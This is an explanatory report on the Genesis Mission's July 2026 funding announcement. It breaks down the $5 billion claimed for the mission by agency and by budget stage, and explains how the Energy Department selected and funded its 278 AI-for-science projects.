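# The $5 billion federal commitment to the Genesis Mission, July 2026

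## The Genesis Mission before the July 2026 announcement

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence. On the same day the Department of Energy (DOE), where the programme began, named 278 research projects it had selected. The $5 billion is a total for the whole government, with more than 15 agencies contributing, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The 278 projects came from a single call for proposals, for which DOE had set aside $293 million, equal to less than 6 percent of $5 billion.

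The DOE projects and the White House's $5 billion commitment were easy to confuse because both announcements accompanied the Genesis Mission Summit. The White House release also quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright on "the 278 projects selected today" without mentioning their cost. *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), in the trade magazine Nuclear News, attributes the projects to DOE and the $5 billion to the White House. DOE's web page on *The Genesis Mission* (2025) links to a separate announcement, made the same day, of more than $800 million in commitments from the mission's partners rather than from federal agencies.

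### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons as well as its energy policy, and it runs one of the largest scientific establishments in the world. That establishment began with the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The government wanted to keep control of fissionable material but needed help from university scientists and industrial firms. According to the department's *2024 corporate overview*, the government therefore used contracts under which it owned a site and an outside organisation operated it. DOE still runs most of its national laboratories this way.

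The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. Its *Office of Science National Laboratories* explains that they do long-term government research and build equipment on a scale that universities and companies cannot match. Ten of them report to DOE's Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024) credits that office with most of the department's basic research, in fields from nuclear physics to biology, and reports that Congress gave DOE's science programmes $8.24 billion for 2024. Other parts of DOE, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, oversee the remaining seven laboratories.

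The Department of Energy (DOE) is suited to run AI for science mostly because it already owns what such research needs. Its laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and in 2022 a DOE project produced the first American exascale machine, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. The laboratories also have particle accelerators and other large instruments, which have produced decades of measurements. These measurements matter because a model trained on text and code has seen very little raw experimental data.

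Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, for example, built a foundation model (a large AI model that scientists can adapt to many tasks) for nuclear and particle physics, using 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes) of data from the laboratory's heavy-ion collider. Clare Zhang, who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics, described the work after a visit by Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and the head of the Genesis Mission. In Zhang (2026), *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, Gil explains that a model's performance on a suitable problem should keep improving as the model grows and trains on more data. He conceded that some problems lack the data and that others need AI methods nobody has invented yet.

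Gil also acknowledged a "massive" gap between the computing that researchers at the laboratories and universities could use and what DOE had. DOE's data and instruments therefore support its claim to the job better than its computers do, and it has turned to private companies for more machines. By the end of 2025, it had initial agreements with 24 companies.

### What the order set out to do

President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers and money, but it cannot give them more money.

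The text, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and describes it as part of a race for dominance in AI. DOE is to connect the government's computers, scientific datasets and laboratory equipment in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers will use the data to train foundation models for particular sciences. They will then build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. Trump gave DOE overall responsibility for this work and gave his science adviser, Kratsios, general leadership across the agencies.

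Trump also gave DOE 60 days to propose at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance", in fields that had to include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. DOE had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a first working version of the platform on at least one of the challenges.

In a press release issued the same day as the order, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the Department of Energy promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". This is the mission's best-known goal, but it does not appear in the order. Officials have since reworded it. In February 2026 Kratsios spoke of doubling "the pace of discovery", and in July the White House wrote of doubling "America's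 R&D output".

The differences matter because productivity is output per unit of input. If a country doubled its research budget and got twice as many discoveries, its output would double but its productivity would not change. Gil came closest to a usable definition in an Axios interview, *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, which gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of research and development spending. On that reading, each dollar should buy twice as much science.

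It is unclear how anyone would measure the doubling. At a House Science Committee hearing in December 2025, Representative Jeff Hurd asked Gil about the mission's timeframe, and Gil did not give one. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil offered four measures of success: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists adopt the models. A laboratory could do well on all four without making any more discoveries. In the order, Trump had asked for a yearly report on "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", which are closer to results. Gil's targets in the Axios interview are easier to check than the doubling: error-free quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

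### From the order to the July summit

Trump's order included no money. Agencies could act only with funds that Congress provided, a limit the order states six times with the phrase "subject to available appropriations" and once with a close variant.

DOE announced the first Genesis awards, worth over $320 million, on 10 December 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) divides them into four groups. One award created the American Science Cloud, to store and distribute data and models, and another created a consortium of laboratories to build the models. The rest went to 14 projects on robotics and automated experiments and 37 awards for preparing data and refining models. Part of the money came from the tax and spending law that Trump had signed in July 2025, before the mission existed. Zhang also noticed that DOE had opened some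 of these competitions in 2024. The first Genesis awards were therefore partly older programmes under a new name, so money described as "for Genesis" is not necessarily new.

On 12 February 2026 DOE published its list of 26 research goals, the National Science and Technology Challenges, all within its own fields of discovery science, energy and national security. The department's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) lists examples ranging from digitising eight decades of nuclear research to making decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster. In the same release, Kratsios looked forward to "expanding the list of challenges across Federal agencies". That week DOE also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and other partners take part.

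The call for proposals, a Request for Applications (RFA), followed on 17 March. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) invited teams from the national laboratories, industry and universities to work on more than 20 of the challenges. DOE selected the 278 projects announced in July from the applications it received.

Japan became the mission's first foreign partner on 4 June, when the Department of Energy and two Japanese ministries announced a plan to invest $1 billion over five years, half from each country. Eleven joint teams are to work on subjects such as fusion, quantum information and automated laboratories, according to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026).

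Until the summer of 2026, the Genesis Mission was largely a DOE programme, built on the department's own laboratories, challenges and awards. At the July summit, the White House presented it as a "whole-of-government initiative" and added challenges in areas such as childhood cancer, veterans' health and space data, where other agencies hold the expertise and most of the records. By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects, 33 challenges and 20 participating agencies, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The fact sheet uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier DOE documents used "AI". The administration adopted the newer term in the autumn of 2026 for all AI, regardless of capability.

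### How federal money reaches a researcher

Federal research money goes through several stages between Congress and a laboratory, and officials can announce it at any of them. Suppose, for example, that a chemist at a state university wants $600,000 to test whether an AI model can pick better battery materials.

1. In January 2026 Congress passes a law that gives DOE $100 million for AI research. This is an *appropriation*: legal authority for an agency to spend a sum on a stated purpose. Under the Constitution no money can leave the Treasury without one. The law covers *fiscal year* 2026, which runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 and takes its name from the year in which it ends. The president's budget office then releases the money to DOE in portions.
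2. In March DOE invites proposals, and in April the chemist applies.
3. In July DOE publishes a list of winners with the chemist's project on it. The formal name for this is *selection for award negotiations*. The university may well issue a press release, but it has no right to any money yet. DOE and the university still have to settle the terms.
4. On 10 September both sides sign the grant. DOE has now incurred an *obligation*, a legally binding promise to pay.
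5. From October DOE transfers the money in instalments as the work goes on. Budget officials call these payments *outlays*. The calendar has moved into fiscal year 2027, but the chemist is still spending money from 2026.

The 278 projects were at the third step on 22 July. The Department of Energy (DOE) warned at the end of its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), that selection is "not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding" and that it could cancel negotiations for any reason.

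Congress usually sets a period, often one year or several, within which an agency must obligate its funds. Any funds not obligated by then lapse, according to the Congressional Budget Office's guide to budget terms. If Congress had provided the $100 million for one year only and the negotiations continued into October, DOE could no longer use that money to sign the chemist's grant.

A longer project carries a different risk, because Congress may not yet have appropriated the money for its later years. If the grant ran for three years and DOE meant to pay for the third from its 2028 budget, funding for that year would be only a plan, however firmly DOE intended to keep to it. According to the Government Accountability Office's budget glossary, the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to take on obligations before Congress has appropriated the money, unless a law specifically allows it. If Congress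 has not passed the new year's appropriations by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that typically holds agencies to the previous year's amounts.

"Commitment" has no fixed place in this sequence. CBO defines an obligation as a legally binding commitment, which would put the word at the fourth step, and DOE used it in much the same sense in its warning about the 278 projects. On the same day, the White House applied "commitments" to more than $5 billion without defining the term. In everyday speech, the word can cover money an agency has already paid out, holds but has not yet awarded, or hopes Congress will provide. DOE's $500 million share of the Japanese partnership includes money of the last kind, because the June announcement made the whole plan "subject to the availability of future appropriations".

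## How the $5 billion divides among federal agencies

The White House announced the $5 billion as a single figure and did not publish each agency's share. Six agencies announced the amounts they would contribute, in press releases or in remarks at the July summit. Those amounts add up to about $3.7 billion, so nearly $1.3 billion of the total has no public breakdown.

The table takes each number at face value. An agency that promised "over $200 million", for example, counts for exactly $200 million.

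| Agency and purpose | Amount announced | Period | Status on 22 July 2026 | Counted here ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | over $200 million | FY2026 | "On track" for commitment that year | 200 |
| War | over $1.3 billion | FY2027 | Planned, awaiting appropriation | 1,300 |
| National Institutes of Health | over $1.2 billion | FY2026 and FY2027 | Part obligated, part planned | 1,200 |
| National Science Foundation: automated laboratories | $380 million | Four years | Winning teams announced | 380 |
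| National Science Foundation: data infrastructure | $83 million | Not given | Awards announced | 83 |
| National Science Foundation: datasets for AI | up to $100 million | Not given | Call for proposals open | 100 |
| Energy: the 278 projects | over $250 million | Up to several years | Selected, terms under negotiation | 250 |
| Interior | about $110 million | FY2025 and FY2026 | From past and current budgets | 110 |
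| NASA | over $100 million | "The next few years" | Administrator's estimate | 100 |
| **Sum of published figures** | | | | **3,723** |
| **Remainder of the $5 billion** | | | | **1,277** |

The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, provide almost three-quarters of the itemised money. DOE, which started the mission, provides only 7 percent. But that figure covers only the 278 projects, not the department's spending on the shared computing platform or its earlier Genesis awards.

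The amounts in the last column cover different periods, so they are not all annual figures. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, will spread its $380 million for laboratories over four years, or about $95 million a year. The Department of War plans to commit $1.3 billion in a single year.

Adding the column also assumes that the White House calculated its total from the agencies' public figures. This is likely for at least the Department of War, because FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the $5 billion as the agencies' combined commitment and gives the department's money as an example. NIH, NSF and the Department of the Interior presented their sums as support for the mission but did not say whether the White House had included them in its total.

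### War and NIH

The Department of War expects to provide more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. Almost nine-tenths of that money depends on the 2027 fiscal year, which had not begun when the White House announced the total.

The Department of War has published a budget for only one project within its two-year total of $1.5 billion. The project, the Digital Biosecurity Forge (DB-FORGE), is a high-performance computing system that the department is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of DOE's weapons laboratories. DB-FORGE is to receive $30 million in 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027, together 12 percent of the department's total.

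The public description of the other $1.3 billion or so is much vaguer. MyChesCo reports that the Department of War is "aligning" research funding in biomanufacturing, human health and biosecurity with the mission. Some of this money would probably have gone to the same research without the Genesis Mission, but the department has not said how much.

NIH was more open about what it counted. In the agency's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that more than $1.2 billion in funding over fiscal years 2026 and 2027 was "aligned" to its challenges. That total includes money NIH had already promised to researchers and money it hoped to have the following year, but Bhattacharya did not say how much of each.

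"Aligned" could cover research planned before NIH had any Genesis programme. For example, a grant signed in January 2026 for a team using AI to find new uses for old drugs would count, even if the team had applied long before the programme existed and had not changed its plans since, because drug repurposing is among the challenges that NIH adopted in July. Bhattacharya wrote that NIH "has been actively investing" in these areas. He promised new funding opportunities "alongside" the $1.2 billion, but did not say how much they would be worth.

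### The science foundation, Interior, NASA and Energy

NSF announced the most detailed set of contributions. The largest is $380 million for 20 teams to build a network of automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. The title of NSF's announcement calls this a $400 million investment, a figure several news outlets repeated, but that includes more than $20 million from the Astera Institute, a private philanthropy. Only the $380 million is federal money.

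*Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* also lists "over $80 million" for data infrastructure and "up to $100 million" for datasets that AI models can use. Stone was running NSF at the time. Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, an American non-profit that follows state and federal technology policy, gives the infrastructure amount as $83 million, for six data centres and some planning grants. Proposals for the datasets were due on 4 November 2026, five weeks into fiscal year 2027, so NSF could not sign any of those grants in fiscal year 2026.

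Stone also announced a "Dear Colleague Letter", NSF's usual form of notice to researchers, encouraging them to fit proposals for existing programmes to the mission's goals. The letter has no funding of its own. But a chemist who would have won an ordinary NSF grant anyway could now describe the same work as Genesis research, and NSF could count the grant toward the mission's total without spending any more than before.

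The Department of the Interior's contribution is the clearest case of older money being counted in the $5 billion. *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the contribution at about $110 million "in fiscal years 2025 and 2026". Interior did not say how much came from each year. Fiscal year 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, eight weeks before President Trump launched the mission. Agencies can sometimes use one year's money in the next, so Interior may have spent some of its 2025 budget on the mission after the launch. More likely, officials looked back over the department's research and counted the parts that fit the mission's challenges.

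The same announcement also includes a larger amount, about $405 million, for "ongoing scientific research and data collection". Interior did not describe this money as a contribution to the mission, so it is not in the table.

NASA's figure is the least firm. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* reports that NASA administrator Jared Isaacman estimated the agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years. NASA's own release gives no amount and describes the agency as still "exploring" how its missions and data could help.

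The figure for DOE comes from Darío Gil, who told the summit that over $250 million from the department's budget would pay for the 278 projects. DOE offered $293 million in its March call for proposals. AIP describes the largest award, $60 million, as about one-fifth of the projects' funding, which fits $293 million better than $250 million. Using the higher figure would add only $43 million to the total.

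Other agencies offered help without stating a dollar amount. *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), from UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that do research together, lists data from the Department of Agriculture and health records from the Department of Veterans Affairs, but gives no dollar amounts for either. The Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches New Initiative Using AI to Modernize Transportation Infrastructure* (2026) announces a plan to use AI on roads and other infrastructure, also without a dollar amount. The Department of Agriculture planned to start a research challenge on crop data later in 2026, according to RFD-TV's *USDA* (2026). The White House also gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) roles in the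 challenges, but gave no dollar amounts.

### How much of the money agencies already had

On 22 July, the money in the table ranged from signed grants to amounts hoped for in a future budget, so researchers are more likely to receive some of it than the rest.

NIH had obligated part of its $1.2 billion, and Interior had presumably obligated most of its 2025 money. Neither agency gave an amount, so the share of the $5 billion that was legally binding that day is unknown.

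DOE had selected winners for its $250 million but was still negotiating with them. NSF had picked its 20 laboratory teams but did not say whether it had obligated all four years of funding or would add money each year. The Department of War had until 30 September to commit its $200 million for 2026.

A large part of the total depended on Congress. AIP reported in late July that spending bills for fiscal year 2027 had made little public progress, and both chambers were about to spend weeks away from Washington. The Department of War's $1.3 billion for that year is 35 percent of the $3.7 billion itemised. An unknown part of NIH's $1.2 billion is also planned for 2027. If nearly all of it fell in that year, the share awaiting appropriation would reach 67 percent. NASA's later contributions would add to that amount.

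Money can be legally committed without being new. A signed NIH grant is as firm as federal research money gets, but if NIH would have signed it anyway, the mission has not added to the country's research. NIH's total, Interior's $110 million and the part of War's money outside DB-FORGE come to about $2.6 billion. The agencies described these sums largely as research that fits the mission, and their statements don't show how much of the money is new.

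DOE's $250 million looks more like new activity, because the department created the competition for the mission and researchers wrote their proposals in response. NSF's laboratories are harder to classify. NSF called them a "core" contribution to Genesis, but also said they carried out a priority of the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, four months before the mission began.

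### What might make up the missing $1.3 billion

Rounding explains some of the gap. War, NIH and NASA each gave their figure as "more than" a round number. If each of those figures was almost $100 million too low, and DOE's almost $50 million too low, the total would rise by about $450 million. That is the most rounding could plausibly add, and it would leave more than $800 million unexplained.

The White House has not explained the rest, so what follows is inference. Several known sums are the right kind of size.

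| Possible addition | Amount | Reason to include it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE's Genesis awards of December 2025 | over $320 million | Federal money, awarded for the mission | The White House described its commitments as "expanding" the mission, which suggests later money |
| Further DOE awards, announced in October 2026 | $159 million | Gil said in July that more awards would follow in the autumn | DOE had not yet announced the winners |
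| The president's 2027 budget request for the mission | $1 billion | War and NIH both counted plans for 2027 | It may overlap with money already in the sum |
| DOE's half of the partnership with Japan | $500 million | A federal pledge made seven weeks earlier | The White House said that announcements on international work were still to come |
| Interior's continuing research | about $405 million | It appeared in Interior's Genesis announcement | Interior listed it apart from its $110 million for the mission |

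The December awards are the most natural candidate, but GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* treats them as earlier funding that the July announcement built on. The White House could still have counted them, since DOE made them two weeks after the mission's launch and Interior counted money from before the mission existed. The July total could also have included, as planned awards, the October awards that appear in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

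More than one combination of additional items brings the sum within about 1 percent of the official $5 billion. Adding the December awards, the Japanese partnership and Interior's continuing research brings it to $4.95 billion, while adding the December awards and the 2027 budget request brings it to $5.04 billion. The two combinations share only the December awards. With this many candidates, some combination was bound to come close, so a match is very weak evidence that the White House did the same addition.

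Agencies that published no figure could also account for the gap. If 20 agencies contributed and six published figures, the other 14 would need to average about $91 million each, which is not far below the figures for Interior and NASA. Science Societies, an alliance of crop, soil and environmental science associations, names the EPA and the Department of Agriculture among the agencies behind the $5 billion, but its list omits Interior, so it seems incomplete.

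The $5 billion may also include contributions that are not cash. The White House wrote that agencies would provide datasets and research facilities as well as awards and funding opportunities. If officials put a dollar value on access to a telescope archive or a set of medical records, that access could account for hundreds of millions of dollars that no agency would pay to researchers. The White House did not indicate in its release whether officials did this.

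Much of the unaccounted-for money probably belongs to DOE. War and NIH counted all funding that fit the mission over two budget years. DOE's published $250 million covers only one competition, although the department also runs the laboratories and is building the platform the other agencies will rely on. If DOE had counted as broadly as NIH did, its share would almost certainly be far larger.

### Why some reports gave the whole $5 billion to the 278 projects

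Skinner described DOE's announcement as "278 awards sharing up to $5 billion". The Next Web also linked the two figures in the summary at the top of *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, describing agencies as pledging over $5 billion and "funding 278 AI-for-science projects".

Both accounts are wrong, but the mistake was easy to make. The only dollar figure in the text of DOE's release was the $60 million for the largest project. The White House release also mentioned the projects, and its only figure was the $5 billion. A reporter looking for the cost of the projects that day would have found no obvious figure except the $5 billion.

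Under the mistaken version, the 278 projects would share the full $5 billion and receive an average of $18 million each. The $250 million that Gil announced gives an average of about $900,000, or less than $700,000 without the largest award. That award is also too large a share of the project money for the mistaken version to be true. At $60 million, it is about one-fifth of what DOE set aside for the projects but only 1.2 percent of $5 billion.

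Skinner's article lists the contributions from NSF and the Department of War separately from the $5 billion that it assigns to DOE's projects. If these amounts were separate, the agencies would have announced more than $7 billion in total. The White House announced $5 billion because its figure already included those contributions. Researchers will get most of the $5 billion, if they get it at all, through programmes other than the 278 projects.

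The total should also exclude the $800 million from the mission's partners, because the White House described its $5 billion as "Federal commitments".

### Why the number of agencies varies

The White House and NASA both said that "more than 15" agencies are participating, while AIP, FedScoop and UIDP reported 20 in the same week. Neither the White House nor DOE has published a list of all 20.

The number of agencies depends partly on whether those within a larger department are counted separately. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) belongs to DOE. The White House named the CDC and NIST as separate participants in a challenge on biological threats, so GovCon Wire counted six agencies working on it.

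The July release lists 12 participants, counting each department once and counting NIST as Commerce, or 15 if NIH, the CDC and the NNSA are counted separately. At least five of the 20 agencies are therefore missing from the release. They may be contributing data or advice rather than money, or they may account for part of the gap.

The difference in agency counts does not reflect agencies joining or leaving. In October, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) still cited more than 15 agencies, while DOE counted 20 on the mission's anniversary in November.

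### The October announcement and the $5 billion

On 8 October 2026 the White House published a fact sheet, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), with a headline figure of more than $6 billion. That figure did not replace or raise the July total. According to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), the White House described the new initiatives as building on earlier investments, including the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission.

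A $1.5 billion NSF programme for independent research laboratories is large enough to fill the whole gap in the July total, but it probably doesn't explain the gap, because the White House listed it as a separate earlier investment.

The October package combines federal money with a larger sum pledged by companies, universities, philanthropies and the state of Georgia, so the two announcements do not add up to $11 billion in government funding. Eleven companies offered $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits for the Genesis Mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia. Universities, companies and the state of Georgia promised another $1 billion for scientific computing, and companies and philanthropies promised more than $310 million to support NSF's independent laboratories. These pledges total about $3.7 billion.

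Some federal money may also appear in both the July and October announcements. The October items include a $1.8 billion project by NIH, DOE and the non-profit research organisation Biohub to build computer models of cells and other biological systems. The challenges to which NIH committed $1.2 billion in July already included predicting how living systems behave. If NIH plans to pay its share of the new project from its 2027 budget, it may have announced the same money twice.

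## How the Energy Department selected the 278 projects

The 278 projects came from a competition that the Department of Energy (DOE) opened on 17 March 2026. DOE wrote in its Request for Applications that it expected to spend $293.76 million "in prior and current fiscal year funds", meaning money that Congress had already provided. Researchers could propose work on 21 topics, 17 from the National Science and Technology Challenges and four on the needs of the mission's shared platform.

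Each topic contained narrower focus areas, which belonged to particular Department of Energy (DOE) offices. Those offices seem to have supplied their own funding. In April, DOE removed two offices from the competition because they had no funds in it, which eliminated one focus area. A team studying proteins was therefore probably competing more with other biologists than with reactor designers.

### Who could apply

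The chemist in the earlier example, who wants $600,000 for battery research, would have needed a partner before applying. DOE sorted institutions into three groups: its own national laboratories and research facilities; companies; and universities, non-profits and others. A small team had to include at least two of these groups, so a university and a national laboratory qualified but two national laboratories did not. Partners had to contribute ideas, though DOE did not have to pay them.

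The chemist's university could lead only one application in each focus area, so it had to choose if a colleague also wanted to lead one in the same area. The chemist could lead only one application in the whole competition but could join any number of other teams. Foreign institutions and other federal agencies could join a team but not lead one.

DOE set stricter terms for companies, which had to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of their own share of the research. In an example from the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a company whose work costs $100 pays $20 and DOE pays $80. For technology demonstrations, the non-federal contribution rose to half the total cost. DOE also expected companies to receive no more than about a fifth of the money a team requested.

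DOE allowed applicants to use AI in writing their proposals but required them to disclose it unless they had used it only to edit a draft. The department warned that submitting an AI-written research plan could count as misconduct.

### The two sizes of award

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test whether AI improves a way of doing research | Develop an approach that has already shown results |
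| Budget for the whole team | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Required partners | Two of the three groups | At least one national laboratory and one company |
| Deadline in 2026 | 1 May | 19 May |

A Phase I team has to measure what DOE calls "AI advantage", such as more accurate predictions or faster experiments. Teams that had already done this could apply directly for Phase II, but DOE expected most of the 2026 awards to be Phase I.

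DOE calculated the Phase II range of $6 million to $15 million from the Phase I budgets. At the lower end, $500,000 for nine months is equivalent to about $667,000 a year. Three times that is $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. At the upper end, $750,000 for nine months is equivalent to $1 million a year. Five times that is $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years.

### How DOE judged the applications

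DOE staff first checked that each application was complete, eligible and relevant, and that it did not duplicate work the department was already funding. Reviewers then judged the rest on the following criteria, which the RFA lists from most to least important:

1. scientific or technical merit and impact
2. the approach and its feasibility
3. the team, its resources and its management
4. commercial potential, for applied technology only
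5. the budget and value for money

The first criterion varied with the type of research. For basic science, DOE asked reviewers how original the idea was and how well it achieved AI advantage. For applied technology, it asked how close the technology was to practical use and whether the project would make it cheaper, safer or more efficient.

A highly rated application could still be turned down, because the official who made the final choice could also consider the money available, the balance of research across DOE, the team's record on current awards and its willingness to share results. In April, DOE added the availability of computing to this list. Applications also went through a separate review for undue influence by foreign governments, and applicants could not appeal its outcome.

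Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the July summit that more than 400 people at DOE and its laboratories had evaluated over 5,000 applications, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission*. They had less than 12 weeks between the Phase I deadline and the announcement. If three people read each application, each person would have read about 38 on average.

The national laboratories therefore supplied both applicants and reviewers. DOE tried to limit this conflict of interest by choosing reviewers with no personal stake and asking applicants to list people who should not judge their work. The laboratories led 31 percent of the winning projects. DOE's announcement did not include how many applications they had led, so that figure alone is not evidence of favouritism.

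### Whether there were really 5,000 full applications

Most of the 5,000 submissions were almost certainly full applications, because DOE did not ask for anything shorter in Phase I, though it did encourage Phase II teams to send a letter of intent first. Agencies sometimes ask researchers for a short preliminary proposal and invite only the best to write a full one. Counting preliminary proposals would make the competition look harder than it was.

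Officials used different terms for the 5,000. Wright called them applications. In June, Darío Gil spoke of "unique proposals" in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. DOE's chief of staff, Carl Coe, called them submissions, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. None of the three gave separate numbers for Phase I and Phase II.

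Duplicate applications, as well as letters of intent, could have inflated the total. DOE discouraged partners from submitting separate applications for the same project but still accepted them. Gil's use of "unique" suggests that he excluded duplicates.

The Energy Department selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of at most about 5.6 percent. If a tenth of the 5,000 were letters or duplicates, the rate would still be only about 6.2 percent. Some Phase II teams were still waiting for a decision in July. The final total of 297 projects would raise the rate to 5.9 percent, assuming 5,000 applications.

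The response was unusually large for DOE. Coe said a major call for proposals usually attracts a few hundred responses. Gil said the total was about two and a half times that of the next largest competition, which would put the earlier record near 2,000. Speaking for DOE at the summit, Gil said the applications came from 800 institutions.

### Who won

The Department of Energy published two sets of numbers, one for the institutions leading projects and another for all those taking part.

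| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Non-profits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| **Total** | **278** | **342** |

Universities lead 60 percent of the projects. Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7 percent, probably because DOE limited what it would pay them.

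Sixteen of DOE's 17 national laboratories are taking part, and each leads more than five projects on average. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads 13. Many laboratories also work on projects that others lead, partly because adding a laboratory was an easy way for a university to meet the partnership rule. For example, Iowa State University leads a project whose only partner is the National Laboratory of the Rockies, according to a DOE list of biology projects. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), which includes the October additions, shows the laboratory leading seven projects and contributing to 30 more.

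### How one project could receive $60 million

The largest award went to Prometheus, a project to use AI in designing, building and running nuclear reactors. It is to receive $60 million over three years, four times the $15 million upper limit for Phase II awards that the Department of Energy announced in March. The listing on the government's grants website gives a maximum award of $16 million.

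The $15 million was a guideline, however, because DOE amended the RFA on 10 April to allow Phase II budgets above or below the range "when appropriate". DOE did not explain in its July announcement why $60 million was appropriate for Prometheus, but the project is unusually broad. It has 32 partners and covers reactor design and licensing, manufacturing and construction, plant operation, and the handling of old nuclear documents. The RFA had a separate focus area for each of these four areas and allowed a Phase II team to combine several, and four separate awards at $15 million each would also have totaled $60 million.

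Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) puts the industry partners' share of the costs at more than $200 million, over three times the federal award. DOE's rules allow companies to count staff time and donated services, as well as cash, toward their share.

### What the other 277 projects receive

Subtracting Prometheus's share from the $250 million that Gil announced leaves $190 million for the other 277 projects, an average of about $690,000. If the total were the full $293.76 million, the average would be about $840,000.

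Only the lower average fits the RFA. Prometheus was the first Phase II award, and Gil said the other Phase II awards would follow in the autumn. The remaining 277 projects must therefore be in Phase I, where no team could request more than $750,000. At that maximum, they would cost $208 million, and all the July selections, including Prometheus, would cost $268 million. So the $293 million in many news reports is the amount DOE had available, not the amount it awarded in July.

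The $750,000 limit also suggests that Gil counted all three years of Prometheus. If he had counted only one year, at $20 million, the other projects would have averaged about $830,000, again above the limit. Idaho National Laboratory described the $60 million as "subject to appropriations", so some of Gil's $250 million probably depends on future decisions by Congress. That portion would be about $40 million if DOE pays for Prometheus in equal yearly amounts.

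### From selection to payment

DOE's July announcement lists "278 awards", but DOE could still withdraw any of them during negotiations. Under the RFA, selected teams do not yet have permission to start work.

The negotiations cover the budget and any special conditions. DOE may fund only part of a proposal. To save time, it prepared standard contracts that teams could sign as written. A team could ask for changes, but this would delay its award.

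The contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules for federal grants. DOE offered two versions. In one, it reimburses a team's costs, much as it would under a grant. In the other, it pays only when the team completes an agreed milestone, so the team covers its own costs until then.

DOE normally signs one agreement with a project's lead institution, which then pays its partners, but it pays national laboratories directly through their existing contracts. If $200,000 of the chemist's $600,000 were for work at a national laboratory, DOE would sign a $400,000 agreement with the university and send the other $200,000 to the laboratory.

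DOE had hoped projects would begin by 1 July, but it announced the winners three weeks after that date. In August, its biology programme published a list of 58 selections and still warned that DOE might cancel negotiations.

### The October awards

On 8 October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 more Phase II awards, worth $159 million, and six more Phase I projects. These Phase II awards average $13.25 million, near the top of the original range. The organizations leading them include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the national laboratory Fermilab and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company developing fusion power.

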